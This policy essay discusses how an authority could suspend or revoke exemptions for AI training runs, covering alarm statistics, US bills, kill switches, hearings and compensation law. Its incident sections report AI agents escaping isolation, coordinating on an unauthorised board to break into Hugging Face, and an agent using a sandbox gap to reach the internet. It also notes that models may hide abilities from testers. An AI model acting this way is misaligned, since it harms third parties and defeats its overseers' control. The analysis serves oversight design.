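If an exemption ends automatically when the compute budget runs out, the authority has nothing left to revoke once a holder openly trains past that point. Exceeding the budget matters as a ground for revocation when the holder conceals the training. Suppose inspectors visit the medical cluster on day 20 and find a second cluster of the same size working on the same run. The holder's records show 6.9e24 FLOP, but the real total is about 1.4e25, and the budget ran out around day 15. A gap that large is hard to explain innocently, but a 3% gap could easily be a measurement error, and in that case the authority should ask for better records before it alleges anything.

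Changes of method are hard to judge, even though they are easy to detect. In the MIRI draft, the holder reports each pre-approved change when it makes it, so inspectors could find any unreported change, however trivial, by comparing a digital fingerprint of the approved code with one from the cluster. Engineers often adjust settings mid-run to fix an instability, and a holder that forgets to report such an adjustment deserves a warning. But a new algorithm that achieves much more with the same compute should be a ground for revocation.

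To revoke an exemption over a false statement, the authority has to show that the statement was wrong and that it influenced the decision to grant the exemption. An apparently honest mistake, like the airline industry's about UV-328, could still justify ending an exemption, but the authority should treat it as no-fault. The authority should require clear evidence before finding deliberate deceit, because that finding might bar the developer from every future exemption.

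Refusing access has to be a ground for revocation, because otherwise a holder hiding a violation would always do better to keep inspectors out. The medical developer might have a fair objection to inspectors reading patient records. The MIRI draft addresses this with supervised access, logs of who looked at what, and protection against copying. If a government keeps foreign inspectors out of a data centre, the run has to stop, even though the developer may have done nothing wrong. Whether the developer or the government refuses access, the authority could suspend the run the same day and revoke the exemption if inspectors still have no access a week later.

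Poor security can be a ground for revocation only if the exemption sets a security standard. A theft does not prove that the holder failed to meet that standard, since a capable state can defeat good defences, and a holder that has had no thefts may just have been lucky.

### Grounds without fault

Revoking an exemption after a theft does not recover the stolen copy. A thief who takes the day-12 snapshot of the medical model has weights trained with about 4.1e24 FLOP, whether or not the original run continues. The reason to stop the run is that the thief might come back for a better snapshot. The authority should therefore suspend training until the holder closes the gap in its security, and revoke the exemption only if the holder cannot.

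New research can make a whole category of runs look dangerous without evidence about any particular run. Suppose researchers find that models trained on a certain collection of protein data can help design toxins. The authority should treat every exemption holder that uses the collection the same way, and consider whether removing the data would be enough. A single paper whose results haven't been reproduced might justify suspending exemptions, but it would probably not justify revoking them.

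A lowered threshold is a harder case. Cutting the MIRI draft's general limit from 1e24 to 5e23 FLOP would not by itself affect the medical run, which needed an exemption anyway. But if governments also capped exempted runs at, say, 5e24 FLOP, the medical run would exceed the cap around day 15. Unless an urgent danger prompted the change, it seems better to let existing runs finish, because they have only weeks left and few developers would start a useful run if the rules might change halfway.

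### How much one alarm proves

A dangerous test result is the hardest ground to apply, because most alarms may be false even when the test is fairly good. Suppose 5% of exempted runs are dangerous, and a test raises an alarm for 90% of the dangerous runs and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 runs:

- 50 are dangerous, and 45 of them set off an alarm
- 950 are safe, and 95 of them set off a false alarm
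- 45 of the 140 alarms are real, so one alarm means about a 32% chance of danger

If those 140 runs are given a second test that is equally accurate and makes its errors independently, it raises an alarm on average for 40.5 of the dangerous runs and 9.5 of the safe ones. A run that sets off both tests therefore has an 81% chance of being dangerous. If the second test raises no alarm, the chance falls back to 5%, the same as before either test.

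If the authority revoked exemptions at the first alarm, it would wrongly end 95 safe runs. Waiting for a second alarm would reduce that to about 10, but four or five dangerous runs would pass the second test and resume. A run with one alarm against it should therefore face closer testing for the rest of its term.

Repeated testing makes automatic revocation look worse. A safe run with four checkpoints would have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm, again assuming independent errors. An authority that revoked after every alarm would end about a third of such runs.

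Suspension avoids most of this problem. The model learns nothing while training is stopped, so waiting for a second test adds little danger as long as the snapshots are secure. If a dangerous run could do $1 billion of damage, a two-day suspension of the medical run would be worth its $960,000 cost even if it had only a one in 1,000 chance of preventing that damage. A single alarm is enough to justify a suspension by that standard.

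The 5% is an invented figure, and nobody knows the real share. The answer depends heavily on it:

| Share of runs that are dangerous | Chance of danger after one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 45% |
| 5% | 32% | 81% |
| 20% | 69% | 95% |

Independence is an even bigger assumption. Two teams could use similar questions and both mistake ordinary knowledge of biology for an ability to design pathogens. Suppose a safe run that set off the first alarm has a 50% chance of setting off the second, instead of 10%. After two alarms, the chance of danger would then be only 46%. If the second team repeated the first test and got the same result, the chance would stay at 32%.

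Shared errors also make a clean result weaker evidence of safety. A model that hides an ability from one team may hide it from the other, so passing the second test would no longer bring the chance of danger all the way back to 5%. The second team should use a different method, such as studying the model's internal workings instead of its answers. Trying both methods on older models beforehand would help show how often they fail together.

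The 46% case also shows why "more likely than not" is the wrong standard for danger. Under that rule, the authority would have to let the run resume despite almost an even chance that the model was dangerous. For a model that might help someone make a pathogen, a much lower probability should be enough if the evidence comes from more than one kind of test. This lower standard will be unfair to some holders whose models were safe, but compensating them makes it easier to defend.

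### The legal tests on offer

The American bills of 2026 define when the government could stop a model, though they would not create a training pause. The first, the FRONTIER Act, concentrated on transparency, independent audits and incident reporting in its July version, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. In the same week, Representative Ted Lieu sponsored a "kill switch" bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

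Two stronger bills followed late in the year. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act in a news release on 3 December (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

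| Proposal | Test for stopping a model | Who decides | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI drafts | "Worrisome" capabilities or behaviours | The treaty's technical agency | Training |
| SAFE AI Act draft | "Serious and immediate danger" for emergency orders; government safety standards for release | Commerce Secretary | Release and internal use, with possible limits on development |
| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | Federal government | Release |
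| FRONTIER Act, revised | A dangerous model, but no binding federal safety standards | Federal government | Blocking of models, with no direct limit on the pace of development |
| Lieu bill | Capable of "catastrophic harm" | Department of Homeland Security | Shutdown of AI systems |
| Anthropic draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Federal court | Release or use |

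The SAFE wording for emergencies comes from a statement by Congresswoman Sara Jacobs in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The phrase "catastrophic harm" comes from Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's test covers a model's use as well as its release.

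The SAFE AI Act is the American proposal that comes closest to governing training. As Hashim and colleagues explain, it would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, set bounds on how fast a company's models gain capabilities or on the "inputs" to their development. Computing power is an obvious input. A developer that exceeded such a bound would be at fault much like an exemption holder that exceeded its compute budget, and the government would not need to prove that the model was dangerous. Most of the bill would take effect after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately.

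The Anthropic draft sets the most demanding test for blocking a model. The harm has to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. After safety advocates criticized the draft, Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which would not change this test. The company may still propose something on training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, as saying that the draft omits some of what Anthropic wants, partly because its ideas about pacing AI development are too new to put into policy language.

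Suppose two different tests show on day 12 that the medical model could help design a pathogen. Under the MIRI test, the agency could halt the run at once. Under the SAFE test, the developer could argue that an unfinished model with no outside users is not an immediate danger. Under the Anthropic test, a judge might well agree that nobody could be hurt until someone released or stole the weights. Requiring imminent harm makes some sense for release, which is often the last step before strangers can use a model. During training, it would usually prevent the authority from acting while little would be lost by stopping.

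### How high the bar should be

Those who want a low bar for revocation can point out that the holder has most of the evidence, and that the authority can undo a mistaken halt but not the spread of a dangerous model. The holder is also asking to do something forbidden to everyone else, so it has less reason to complain about strict conditions than a company in an unrestricted industry. And a model can do damage before its release. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups called for more examination of models before companies use them, whether internally or externally. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a bar as high as Anthropic's could make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

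The best argument for a high bar concerns the incentives of those who would use the power. Officials have a reason to stop too many runs, because they will face an inquiry if they let a disaster happen, but hardly anyone will blame them for a drug that was never discovered. A rival government on the treaty's council has an even plainer motive to stop a run. If the standard is "worrisome", the exemption holder has almost nothing to argue against, since anyone can be worried. A court has less to gain from stopping a run and has to explain its decision. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, gives Anthropic some credit for proposing a test that a court can enforce, though he expects the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent" to determine how well it works.

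Much of this case is against a vague bar more than a low one. An exemption could set a low but clear bar by naming the tests in advance and suspending the run if any of them raises an alarm. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* similarly argues, about recent proposals in California and Congress, that people need to know what evidence triggers a shutdown, who may order it, and whether anyone has tried the procedure. The concern about biased officials remains, and it is strongest for final decisions. Setting a low bar for suspension and a higher one for revocation would address the main concern on each side, but only if suspensions are short enough to harm the holder less than a revocation would.

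### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

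This happened in an evaluation that involved no exemption. If an exempted model did the same at a checkpoint, the attack would be a dangerous test result, which is a ground for revocation that doesn't require finding the holder at fault. The failed isolation might also breach the security conditions, but only if the exemption specified how well the holder must isolate its agents.

OpenAI's response does not settle the question of fault. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company said it would strengthen alignment, training, supervision, infrastructure and incident response. Weak supervision and infrastructure sound like a holder's failings, but perhaps no developer yet knows how to prevent poor alignment. Later improvements are also weak evidence of earlier negligence, and treating them as an admission would discourage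 holders from making them. Mowshowitz's complaint that OpenAI reflected too little on its decision-making and safety culture would be more relevant to fault if an investigation confirmed it.

The legal tests would produce different results. Agents that escape their isolation and attack another company are "worrisome" on any reading. During the attack, they would probably also count as a serious and immediate danger. Anthropic's test looks much harder to meet. It covers cyberattacks and loss of control, but the Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge that damage of more than $1 billion, or dozens of deaths or serious injuries, was imminent. A break-in at one company does not obviously threaten harm on that scale.

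The 700 misbehaving agents presumably ran on the same model or closely related ones, in the same faulty test environment, so one cause could explain all of them and they would not amount to 700 independent alarms. The authority would need to find out whether the model behaved this way elsewhere, and that takes time. The attack was public by 23 July, when the sponsors of the kill-switch bill cited it. METR's investigators spent six days on site and published their findings on 26 August, 34 days after the sponsors cited the attack. If the medical developer had started its run on 23 July, it would have finished five days before the findings came out, so only a suspension could have stopped it in time.

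## Stopping the run and giving the holder a hearing

A suspension has to take effect within the hour, and the holder then needs a fair chance to contest it before the delay ruins the run. If an alarm sounds on day 12 of the medical run, the timetable might be:

| Time after the alarm | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Staff rule out a false alarm or stop the run |
| 1 hour | The authority issues a suspension order or lets the run continue |
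| Same day | The holder seals the latest snapshot and the logs |
| 24 hours | The authority gives written reasons |
| Day 2 | A second team reports its test results |
| Day 5 | The holder replies |
| Day 7 | Hearing |
| Day 10 | The authority lifts the suspension, lifts it on conditions, or revokes the exemption |

With idle chips at $480,000 a day, the full ten days would cost the developer $4.8 million.

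### The alarm and the order

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the network filtering of its sandbox, the isolated environment where it was working, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

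In two and a half hours, the medical cluster would do about 3.6e22 FLOP, or 0.4% of its compute budget. That extra training matters less than what an agent with internet access could do in the same time.

OpenAI already had a rule for serious alarms. Under *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. An exemption could copy this rule, since it makes doubt a reason to stop. But the alarm should reach the reviewing authority at the same time as the holder, because staff facing a deadline have a reason to conclude that it is false. The authority should also test the automatic stop regularly. According to Stan, an order that California's governor signed two days before the incident directs state officials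 to regularly test a planned "kill switch" on frontier models.

A single duty officer should be able to issue the suspension order. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence first, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Consultation is reasonable before shutting down a service with millions of users, but a training run has no users. Under the proposal in MIRI's November 2025 report, a US or Chinese veto could apparently block a suspension. A treaty should let the suspension take effect at once and allow the council to overturn it later.

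### Stopping the job

An order to "stop training" forbids only further changes to the weights. The medical developer could obey it and keep running the day-12 snapshot, for its own research or to write training data for another model. If the alarm was about help with designing pathogens, the danger would remain. The order should therefore prohibit:

- further training of the model or any copy of it
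- running the model, except for tests that the authority has approved
- copying or moving the weights
- training other models on its output

Under a similar American rule, 21 CFR 312.42, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can suspend a drug trial with an order called a clinical hold. The sponsor, usually the drug's maker, may not enrol new patients, and those already in the trial should stop taking the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

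The opposite failure is to stop the model's output while training continues. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. It covers all of the company's research inference, meaning any work in which a model produces output, including the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. Halting output would soon stop reinforcement learning, which needs new attempts, but it might not stop pre-training, in which the model learns from existing text. The medical developer would therefore need a second control that ends the training job itself. This should be easy to build, because the chips in a large run normally exchange results at every step and the run stalls if the network between them goes down.

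Control Room also halts output if the system itself fails. A similar rule for exempted runs would cause some unnecessary stops, which would cost $20,000 an hour for the medical cluster, but failing to stop a run when someone needs to would be much worse.

Experts cited by Stan doubt that a switch is enough, because large models run across many data centres, some of which the company may not control. This objection is strong for a released model but weaker for a training run on one cluster, at least until somebody copies a snapshot.

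A holder might also defy the order. The Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. The maximum is about 40 times the daily cost of the medical cluster, so a developer fined that much could hardly profit from training through a suspension. But the bill would probably not cover this developer, because it is aimed at deployed models and at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model.

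### The OpenAI pauses of 2026

Developers can also stop for much longer than a few hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The pause also covered running those models with tools. ChatGPT and the public programming interface stayed available, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

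This was the second pause in three months. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It says staff then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume, and moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first.

For the medical developer, an 11-day stop would cost about $5.3 million, or 38% of the planned cost of the run. Continuous monitoring would require additional compute, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. That would add substantially to the compute needed for reinforcement learning but little to that needed for pre-training, which involves little inference.

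The pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop and restart frontier training, but weak evidence that a developer would obey an order it disagreed with. OpenAI stopped voluntarily and set its own condition for restarting, saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

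### Sealing the snapshot and logs

An abrupt stop loses all training since the last snapshot, so the order should allow one last save where this is safe. If the alarm concerns an agent's behaviour, the developer can halt its output first and then save the weights. The snapshot should include the optimiser state, a set of running averages that training needs to resume exactly where it stopped. The optimiser state usually takes up several times as much space as the weights.

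The holder then computes a digital fingerprint of the snapshot and the logs and sends it to the authority. Any later change to the files would change the fingerprint, so neither side could alter the evidence unnoticed. The holder should also switch off any automatic deletion of logs, which might otherwise erase the record of the incident within days.

A fingerprint can't show whether other copies exist. By day 12 there may be a dozen daily snapshots, some at a backup site, and the order has to cover them all. Network logs may show a recent transfer, but they won't show a copy that the holder carried out on a drive.

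The holder still needs some access to the sealed snapshot to defend itself. Both sides should be able to run tests on it at a supervised site.

### When the law requires notice first

American law has several rules on when an agency may act before hearing from a licence holder. The general one is section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act. Before an agency begins proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must give the holder written notice of the facts and an opportunity to "demonstrate or achieve compliance", unless the holder acted wilfully or "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". The Act defines a licence to include a "statutory exemption", so the rule would probably cover exemptions that a federal agency granted, but it would not bind an international body.

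An authority could claim the public-safety exception for nearly every AI suspension, which could leave the rule with little effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make an order effective immediately on similar grounds, but 10 CFR 2.202 requires the order to give the reasons for the urgency. The licence holder can ask a hearing officer to set aside the immediate effect on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error", though the order stays in force while the request is pending.

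The FDA separates stopping a trial from ending permission for it. It can stop a trial by telephone with a clinical hold, but unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, it first tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor. To end permission under 21 CFR 312.44, it normally has to propose this in writing, give the sponsor 30 days to reply, and offer a hearing if it rejects the reply.

| Power | When the agency can act before a hearing | What follows, and how soon |
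|---|---|---|
| Licence suspension or revocation, 5 U.S.C. 558(c) | The clause requires notice and a chance to comply, except for wilful breach or public need | No deadline for a hearing in the clause; other laws may set one |
| Clinical hold, 21 CFR 312.42 | Whenever the grounds for a hold exist | Written explanation within 30 days; answer within 30 days of the sponsor's complete response |
| Ordinary termination, 21 CFR 312.44 | Never, if the sponsor replies and requests a hearing in time | The hearing comes first |
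| Immediate termination, 21 CFR 312.44 | Immediate and substantial danger to health | Opportunity for a hearing on reinstatement, with no fixed date |
| Immediately effective nuclear order, 10 CFR 2.202 | Public health, safety or interest, or wilful conduct | Normally 20 days to answer and demand a hearing; no fixed date for the full hearing |

An AI authority should copy the FDA's separation of the two powers but not its deadlines. If the authority took the full 30 days to explain a suspension and another 30 to answer the holder's response, the medical cluster would sit idle for at least 60 days, costing $28.8 million. Even the nuclear rule's 20 days would cost $9.6 million. A duty officer who has enough evidence to stop a run can write down the reasons within a day.

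The halt order in the MIRI draft has none of these protections. *If Anyone Builds It* does not require written reasons, a chance to reply or a deadline, and a state's right to appeal against a slow review does not cover a halt.

### How much process is due

The United States Constitution prohibits the government from taking away property without due process of law. An exemption would probably count as property if the law allowed revocation only on listed grounds, and probably would not if the authority could revoke at will. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out three things to weigh when deciding what procedure the government owes:

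- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard

In Mathews v. Eldridge, the government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits. The Court held that he was not entitled to a hearing before the benefits stopped, because he could submit written evidence first and have a full hearing afterwards.

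For the medical run, the private interest is the cost of idle chips and perhaps a delayed medicine. The risk of error is high, since on the invented figures used earlier, about two-thirds of single alarms come from safe runs. But a hearing before the suspension would do little to reduce that risk, because lawyers cannot tell from one alarm whether the model is dangerous. A second test would help much more, and the government has a strong interest in stopping the run until the result arrives. The authority can therefore suspend the run before holding a hearing.

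The case for a prior hearing is stronger for revocation than for suspension, because the holder loses more and the authority no longer needs to act quickly once training has stopped and the snapshots are secure. Holding a hearing first would therefore do the public very little harm. Since an immediate suspension would give almost the same protection, there is good reason to avoid a power of immediate revocation like the FDA's power of immediate termination.

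The Court's reasoning in *Mathews* also suggests that the hearing should let the holder question the testers. The Court thought written evidence was enough for disability claims partly because most of those claims depended on "routine, standard, and unbiased" medical reports. AI evaluations are not yet routine or standard, so the holder should be able to ask how the testers prompted the model, how they scored the answers, and how often the test had failed before.

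The facts of *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) are closer to a failed evaluation. New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court allowed the state to suspend him before a full hearing, but held that he was entitled to a prompt one afterwards. Otherwise he could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he was to blame.

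### Secret evidence

Some of the evidence against a holder may be too sensitive to disclose. Test questions about pathogens could help someone make a pathogen, and a developer that saw them could train its next model to pass the test. A government may know about a hidden cluster only from a spy. The MIRI draft addresses part of the problem by requiring the agency, if it decides that a declared run violates the treaty, to give all member states enough information to judge for themselves. The agency doesn't have to give the developer any information.

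Courts have ways to test such evidence, but none is fully satisfactory. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a federal appeals court considered a presidential order that forced a Chinese-owned company to sell wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that the company was entitled to see and rebut the unclassified evidence, but not to see the classified evidence. The same right would help the medical developer only if the unclassified evidence contained the substance of the case.

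Britain uses special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret material and argue for the excluded party but generally cannot discuss it with that party. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), the House of Lords held that a person under anti-terrorism restrictions must learn enough about the allegations to instruct the advocate effectively. Two years later, in *Home Office v Tariq*, the Supreme Court did not require as much disclosure to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance. A company that stands to lose a training run might also get less disclosure than AF did.

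A treaty could set its own minimum for disclosure. The medical developer should always receive a summary specific enough to answer, such as "on day 12 the model gave correct instructions for three of the five steps in a laboratory process", rather than just "the model failed a biosecurity test". A cleared expert whom the developer chose from an approved list should see the test questions and the model's answers in full. The authority should not be able to base a revocation on evidence that it withholds from that expert or from the panel hearing the case.

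Evidence from evaluations is easier to check than most intelligence, because the sealed snapshot still exists and a team with no stake in the outcome can repeat the test or design its own. The holder then doesn't have to trust the first team, and the second test may reveal mistakes that a lawyer would miss. Evidence of a hidden cluster is harder to check this way, but the authority can send inspectors to the site and rely on what they find.

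### When a suspension becomes a revocation

The halt order in the MIRI draft has no time limit, and the clinical-hold rule has a milder version of the same defect. The FDA must answer a sponsor's complete response to a hold within 30 days, but the sponsor must wait for permission even if the agency misses the deadline. If every trial under an application stays on hold for a year, the FDA may classify the application as inactive.

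How long a holder can lawfully be made to wait for a decision depends on what the holder stands to lose. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which a suspended bank officer could wait up to 90 days for a decision after asking for a hearing. Mallen, the officer in that case, faced criminal charges, which gave some assurance that the suspension was not baseless. For the medical developer, 90 idle days would cost $43.2 million, about three times the price of the whole run.

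The medical exemption suggests a much shorter limit. Its 45-day term is 16 days longer than the run needs, so if the term keeps running during a suspension, the developer can't finish the run after a suspension of more than 16 days. Cost suggests nearly the same limit. A run stopped at the end of day 12 has 17 days of training left, so after 17 idle days the developer has paid as much for waiting as it would have paid to finish.

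Pausing the term during a suspension would remove the first problem. The holder would benefit from any improvement in training methods in the meantime, but a 30-day suspension would make the remaining budget only about 9% more effective. That seems a fair tradeoff for preventing officials from getting their way by delaying.

Ten days will sometimes be too short, as the 34 days between the first public reports of the Hugging Face attack and METR's findings suggest. An independent panel could allow one extension, to 30 days in total, if the authority explained what it still needed to find out. The time limit should be paused while the holder owes evidence, because otherwise a holder with something to hide would withhold the evidence until the deadline passed.

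The hardest case is when the authority reaches day 30 without deciding. Automatic resumption would protect the holder but might restart a dangerous run because an office was understaffed, while automatic revocation would reward the authority for delaying. It would be better to keep the run stopped and pass the case to the independent panel, which would have five days to decide and would have to lift the suspension unless the evidence met the standard for revocation. The holder could rent out its chips in the meantime, and the rules on compensation would determine who bears the cost of the delay.

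### Resumption on conditions

Even when the danger was real, the authority may be able to let the run continue safely. An FDA hold ends when the sponsor corrects the problems the agency cited or otherwise satisfies the agency that the trial can proceed. The authority should also give precise written reasons for this purpose, so that the holder knows what to correct.

The holder should have to show that its correction works. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, they would produce a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI admits that safety cases for AI cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The authority should therefore check the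 correction with tests the holder has not seen, and repeat them soon after the restart.

Removing the pathogen data would not remove what the medical model had already learned from it. If the day-7 snapshot passes every test, the developer could go back to it and train again on cleaner data. The developer would lose five days of work, $2.4 million and 1.7e24 FLOP (17% of the compute budget). The authority would have to decide whether to replace the lost compute, and it probably should if the developer reported the problem itself.

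Sometimes going back is not enough. OpenAI lifted its general pause after 11 days, but had already said it would not resume training the model involved in the September incident. OpenAI planned a new run with further work on alignment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). An authority could reach the same result by revoking the old run's exemption and inviting the developer to apply for a new exemption, with a new compute budget and review.

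## Compensation under national law when a permission is withdrawn

If the authority revokes the medical exemption at the end of day 20, the developer has spent $9.6 million on chips and has a model trained with about 6.9e24 FLOP that it may not finish. Whether anyone must pay for this depends mainly on national law. A court would ask:

- whether the developer had a property right that the law protects
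- whether the developer could reasonably rely on the exemption
- how to measure the loss

German and American courts have reached very different results on whether a government owes compensation when it withdraws a permission. Nuclear companies in Germany received about €2.4 billion, while the owners of a fishing vessel and of gun parts in the United States received nothing.

### The German nuclear phase-out

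In 2002 Germany decided to phase out nuclear power. The law gave each plant an allowance of electricity it could still produce, which the owner could transfer to a newer plant, but set no closing dates. In late 2010 a new government increased the allowances by enough to keep the plants open for another 12 years on average. Three months later, reactors melted down at Fukushima in Japan. Parliament cancelled the extension in 2011 and set fixed closing dates for the first time.

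E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the 2011 law, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) upheld most of it. The court held that a licence to run a nuclear plant is not property, because it only lifts a ban on a dangerous activity. But the companies owned the plants, and the constitution protects the use of a plant as well as its ownership. That protection extended to the allowances because they determined how much more the plants could be used.

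Germany must always pay for an expropriation, but the court found that this was not one, since the state had acquired nothing. A law that merely restricts the use of property requires payment only in exceptional cases, where the burden on the owner would otherwise be disproportionate. The court found two such cases:

| What the companies lost | Compensation required? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
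| The 2010 extension | No | It was a political decision, the companies had given nothing for it, and it lasted only months |
| 2002 allowances that Vattenfall and RWE could no longer use | Yes | The allowances made up for the original phase-out, and competitors could use all of theirs |
| Investments made because of the extension | Yes, if made between 28 October 2010 and 16 March 2011 | Parliament had encouraged companies to invest |

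The two dates show how precisely a court can define when reliance is reasonable. Reliance became reasonable when parliament voted for the extension, because a company that invested based on a coalition agreement or a draft bill did so at its own risk. It stopped being reasonable when the environment ministry announced a moratorium after Fukushima. By the same reasoning, a developer that rents chips before it receives an exemption, or signs new contracts after a suspension order, does so at its own risk.

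The court accepted that parliament could respond to a change in the public's tolerance of a high-risk technology, even without new evidence that German plants were dangerous. A government that lowered the limit on exempted training runs could make the same argument.

The medical exemption looks more like the 2010 extension than the 2002 allowances, since it permits something new that the law otherwise forbids. A German court would probably not require payment for the lost chance to finish the model, but it might require payment for money spent in reliance on the exemption. A developer that was already training when the pause began, and received an exemption to finish, would have a better claim, because its exemption would be a transitional arrangement like the 2002 allowances. The court held that the government may cut such an arrangement short only if it expects serious harm to important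 public interests from letting it continue, and that a change in political opinion is not enough.

### The 2021 settlement

The court gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to fix the law. Parliament missed the deadline, and in 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that its attempted amendment had not solved the problem. In March 2021 the government settled with the four companies that owned the plants. The environment ministry's summary, the Bundesumweltministerium's *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*, gives the amounts:

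| Company | For electricity it could not produce | For wasted investments | Total from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million | none | €1,425 million |
| RWE | €860 million | €20 million | €880 million |
| EnBW | none | €80 million | €80 million |
| E.ON | none | €42.5 million | €42.5 million |
| Total | €2,285 million | €142.5 million | €2,427.5 million |

Vattenfall also sold some of its allowances to E.ON for €181 million, which brought its total to €1,606 million. The higher figure in the Cyprus Mail's *Germany to pay €2.6bn to close nuclear plants* (2021) appears to include that sale.

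Vattenfall's *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out* confirms that the Swedish state-owned company also agreed to end its separate investment treaty arbitration against Germany. Greentech Media's *Germany Settles Nuclear Phase-Out Legal Disputes* puts that claim at just under €4.7 billion, so Germany paid about 30% of the amount claimed.

About 94% of the compensation was for lost production. EnBW and E.ON, which could use all their allowances, were paid only for wasted investments. The parties used market conditions to value the lost production at €33.22 per megawatt-hour, according to their contract, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021). This was easier than valuing an unfinished AI model would be, because electricity has a market price.

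The companies waited almost ten years for the settlement. Large utilities can survive that, but a small medical developer that had borrowed $9.6 million probably couldn't.

### Withdrawn permits in the United States

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A rule that severely restricts the use of property can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the property. But courts first ask whether the claimant had a property right, and permit holders usually lose on that question.

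The Federal Circuit's *American Pelagic Fishing Company, L.P. v. United States* (2004) shows how much a permit holder can lose without compensation. American Pelagic spent nearly $40 million on the Atlantic Star, a 369-foot freezer trawler for mackerel and herring. Federal bodies had said the industry needed larger ships, and in 1997 the fisheries agency issued the permits. Later that year, after opposition to the ship's size, Congress cancelled them through a clause in a spending law. The clause affected no other vessel at the time.

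The trial court awarded the company $37.3 million. It found that the company had reasonably expected to fish, that the ship had no other profitable use, and that Congress had targeted it. The Federal Circuit reversed without disputing these findings. It held that the permits were not property, because the company could not sell them, they gave no exclusive right to the fish, and the government had kept the power to revoke them. Owning the ship gave the company no right to fish either, since federal law already controlled fishing in those waters when the company bought it. The same court confirmed in *Fishermen's Finest* that such permits are revocable privileges.

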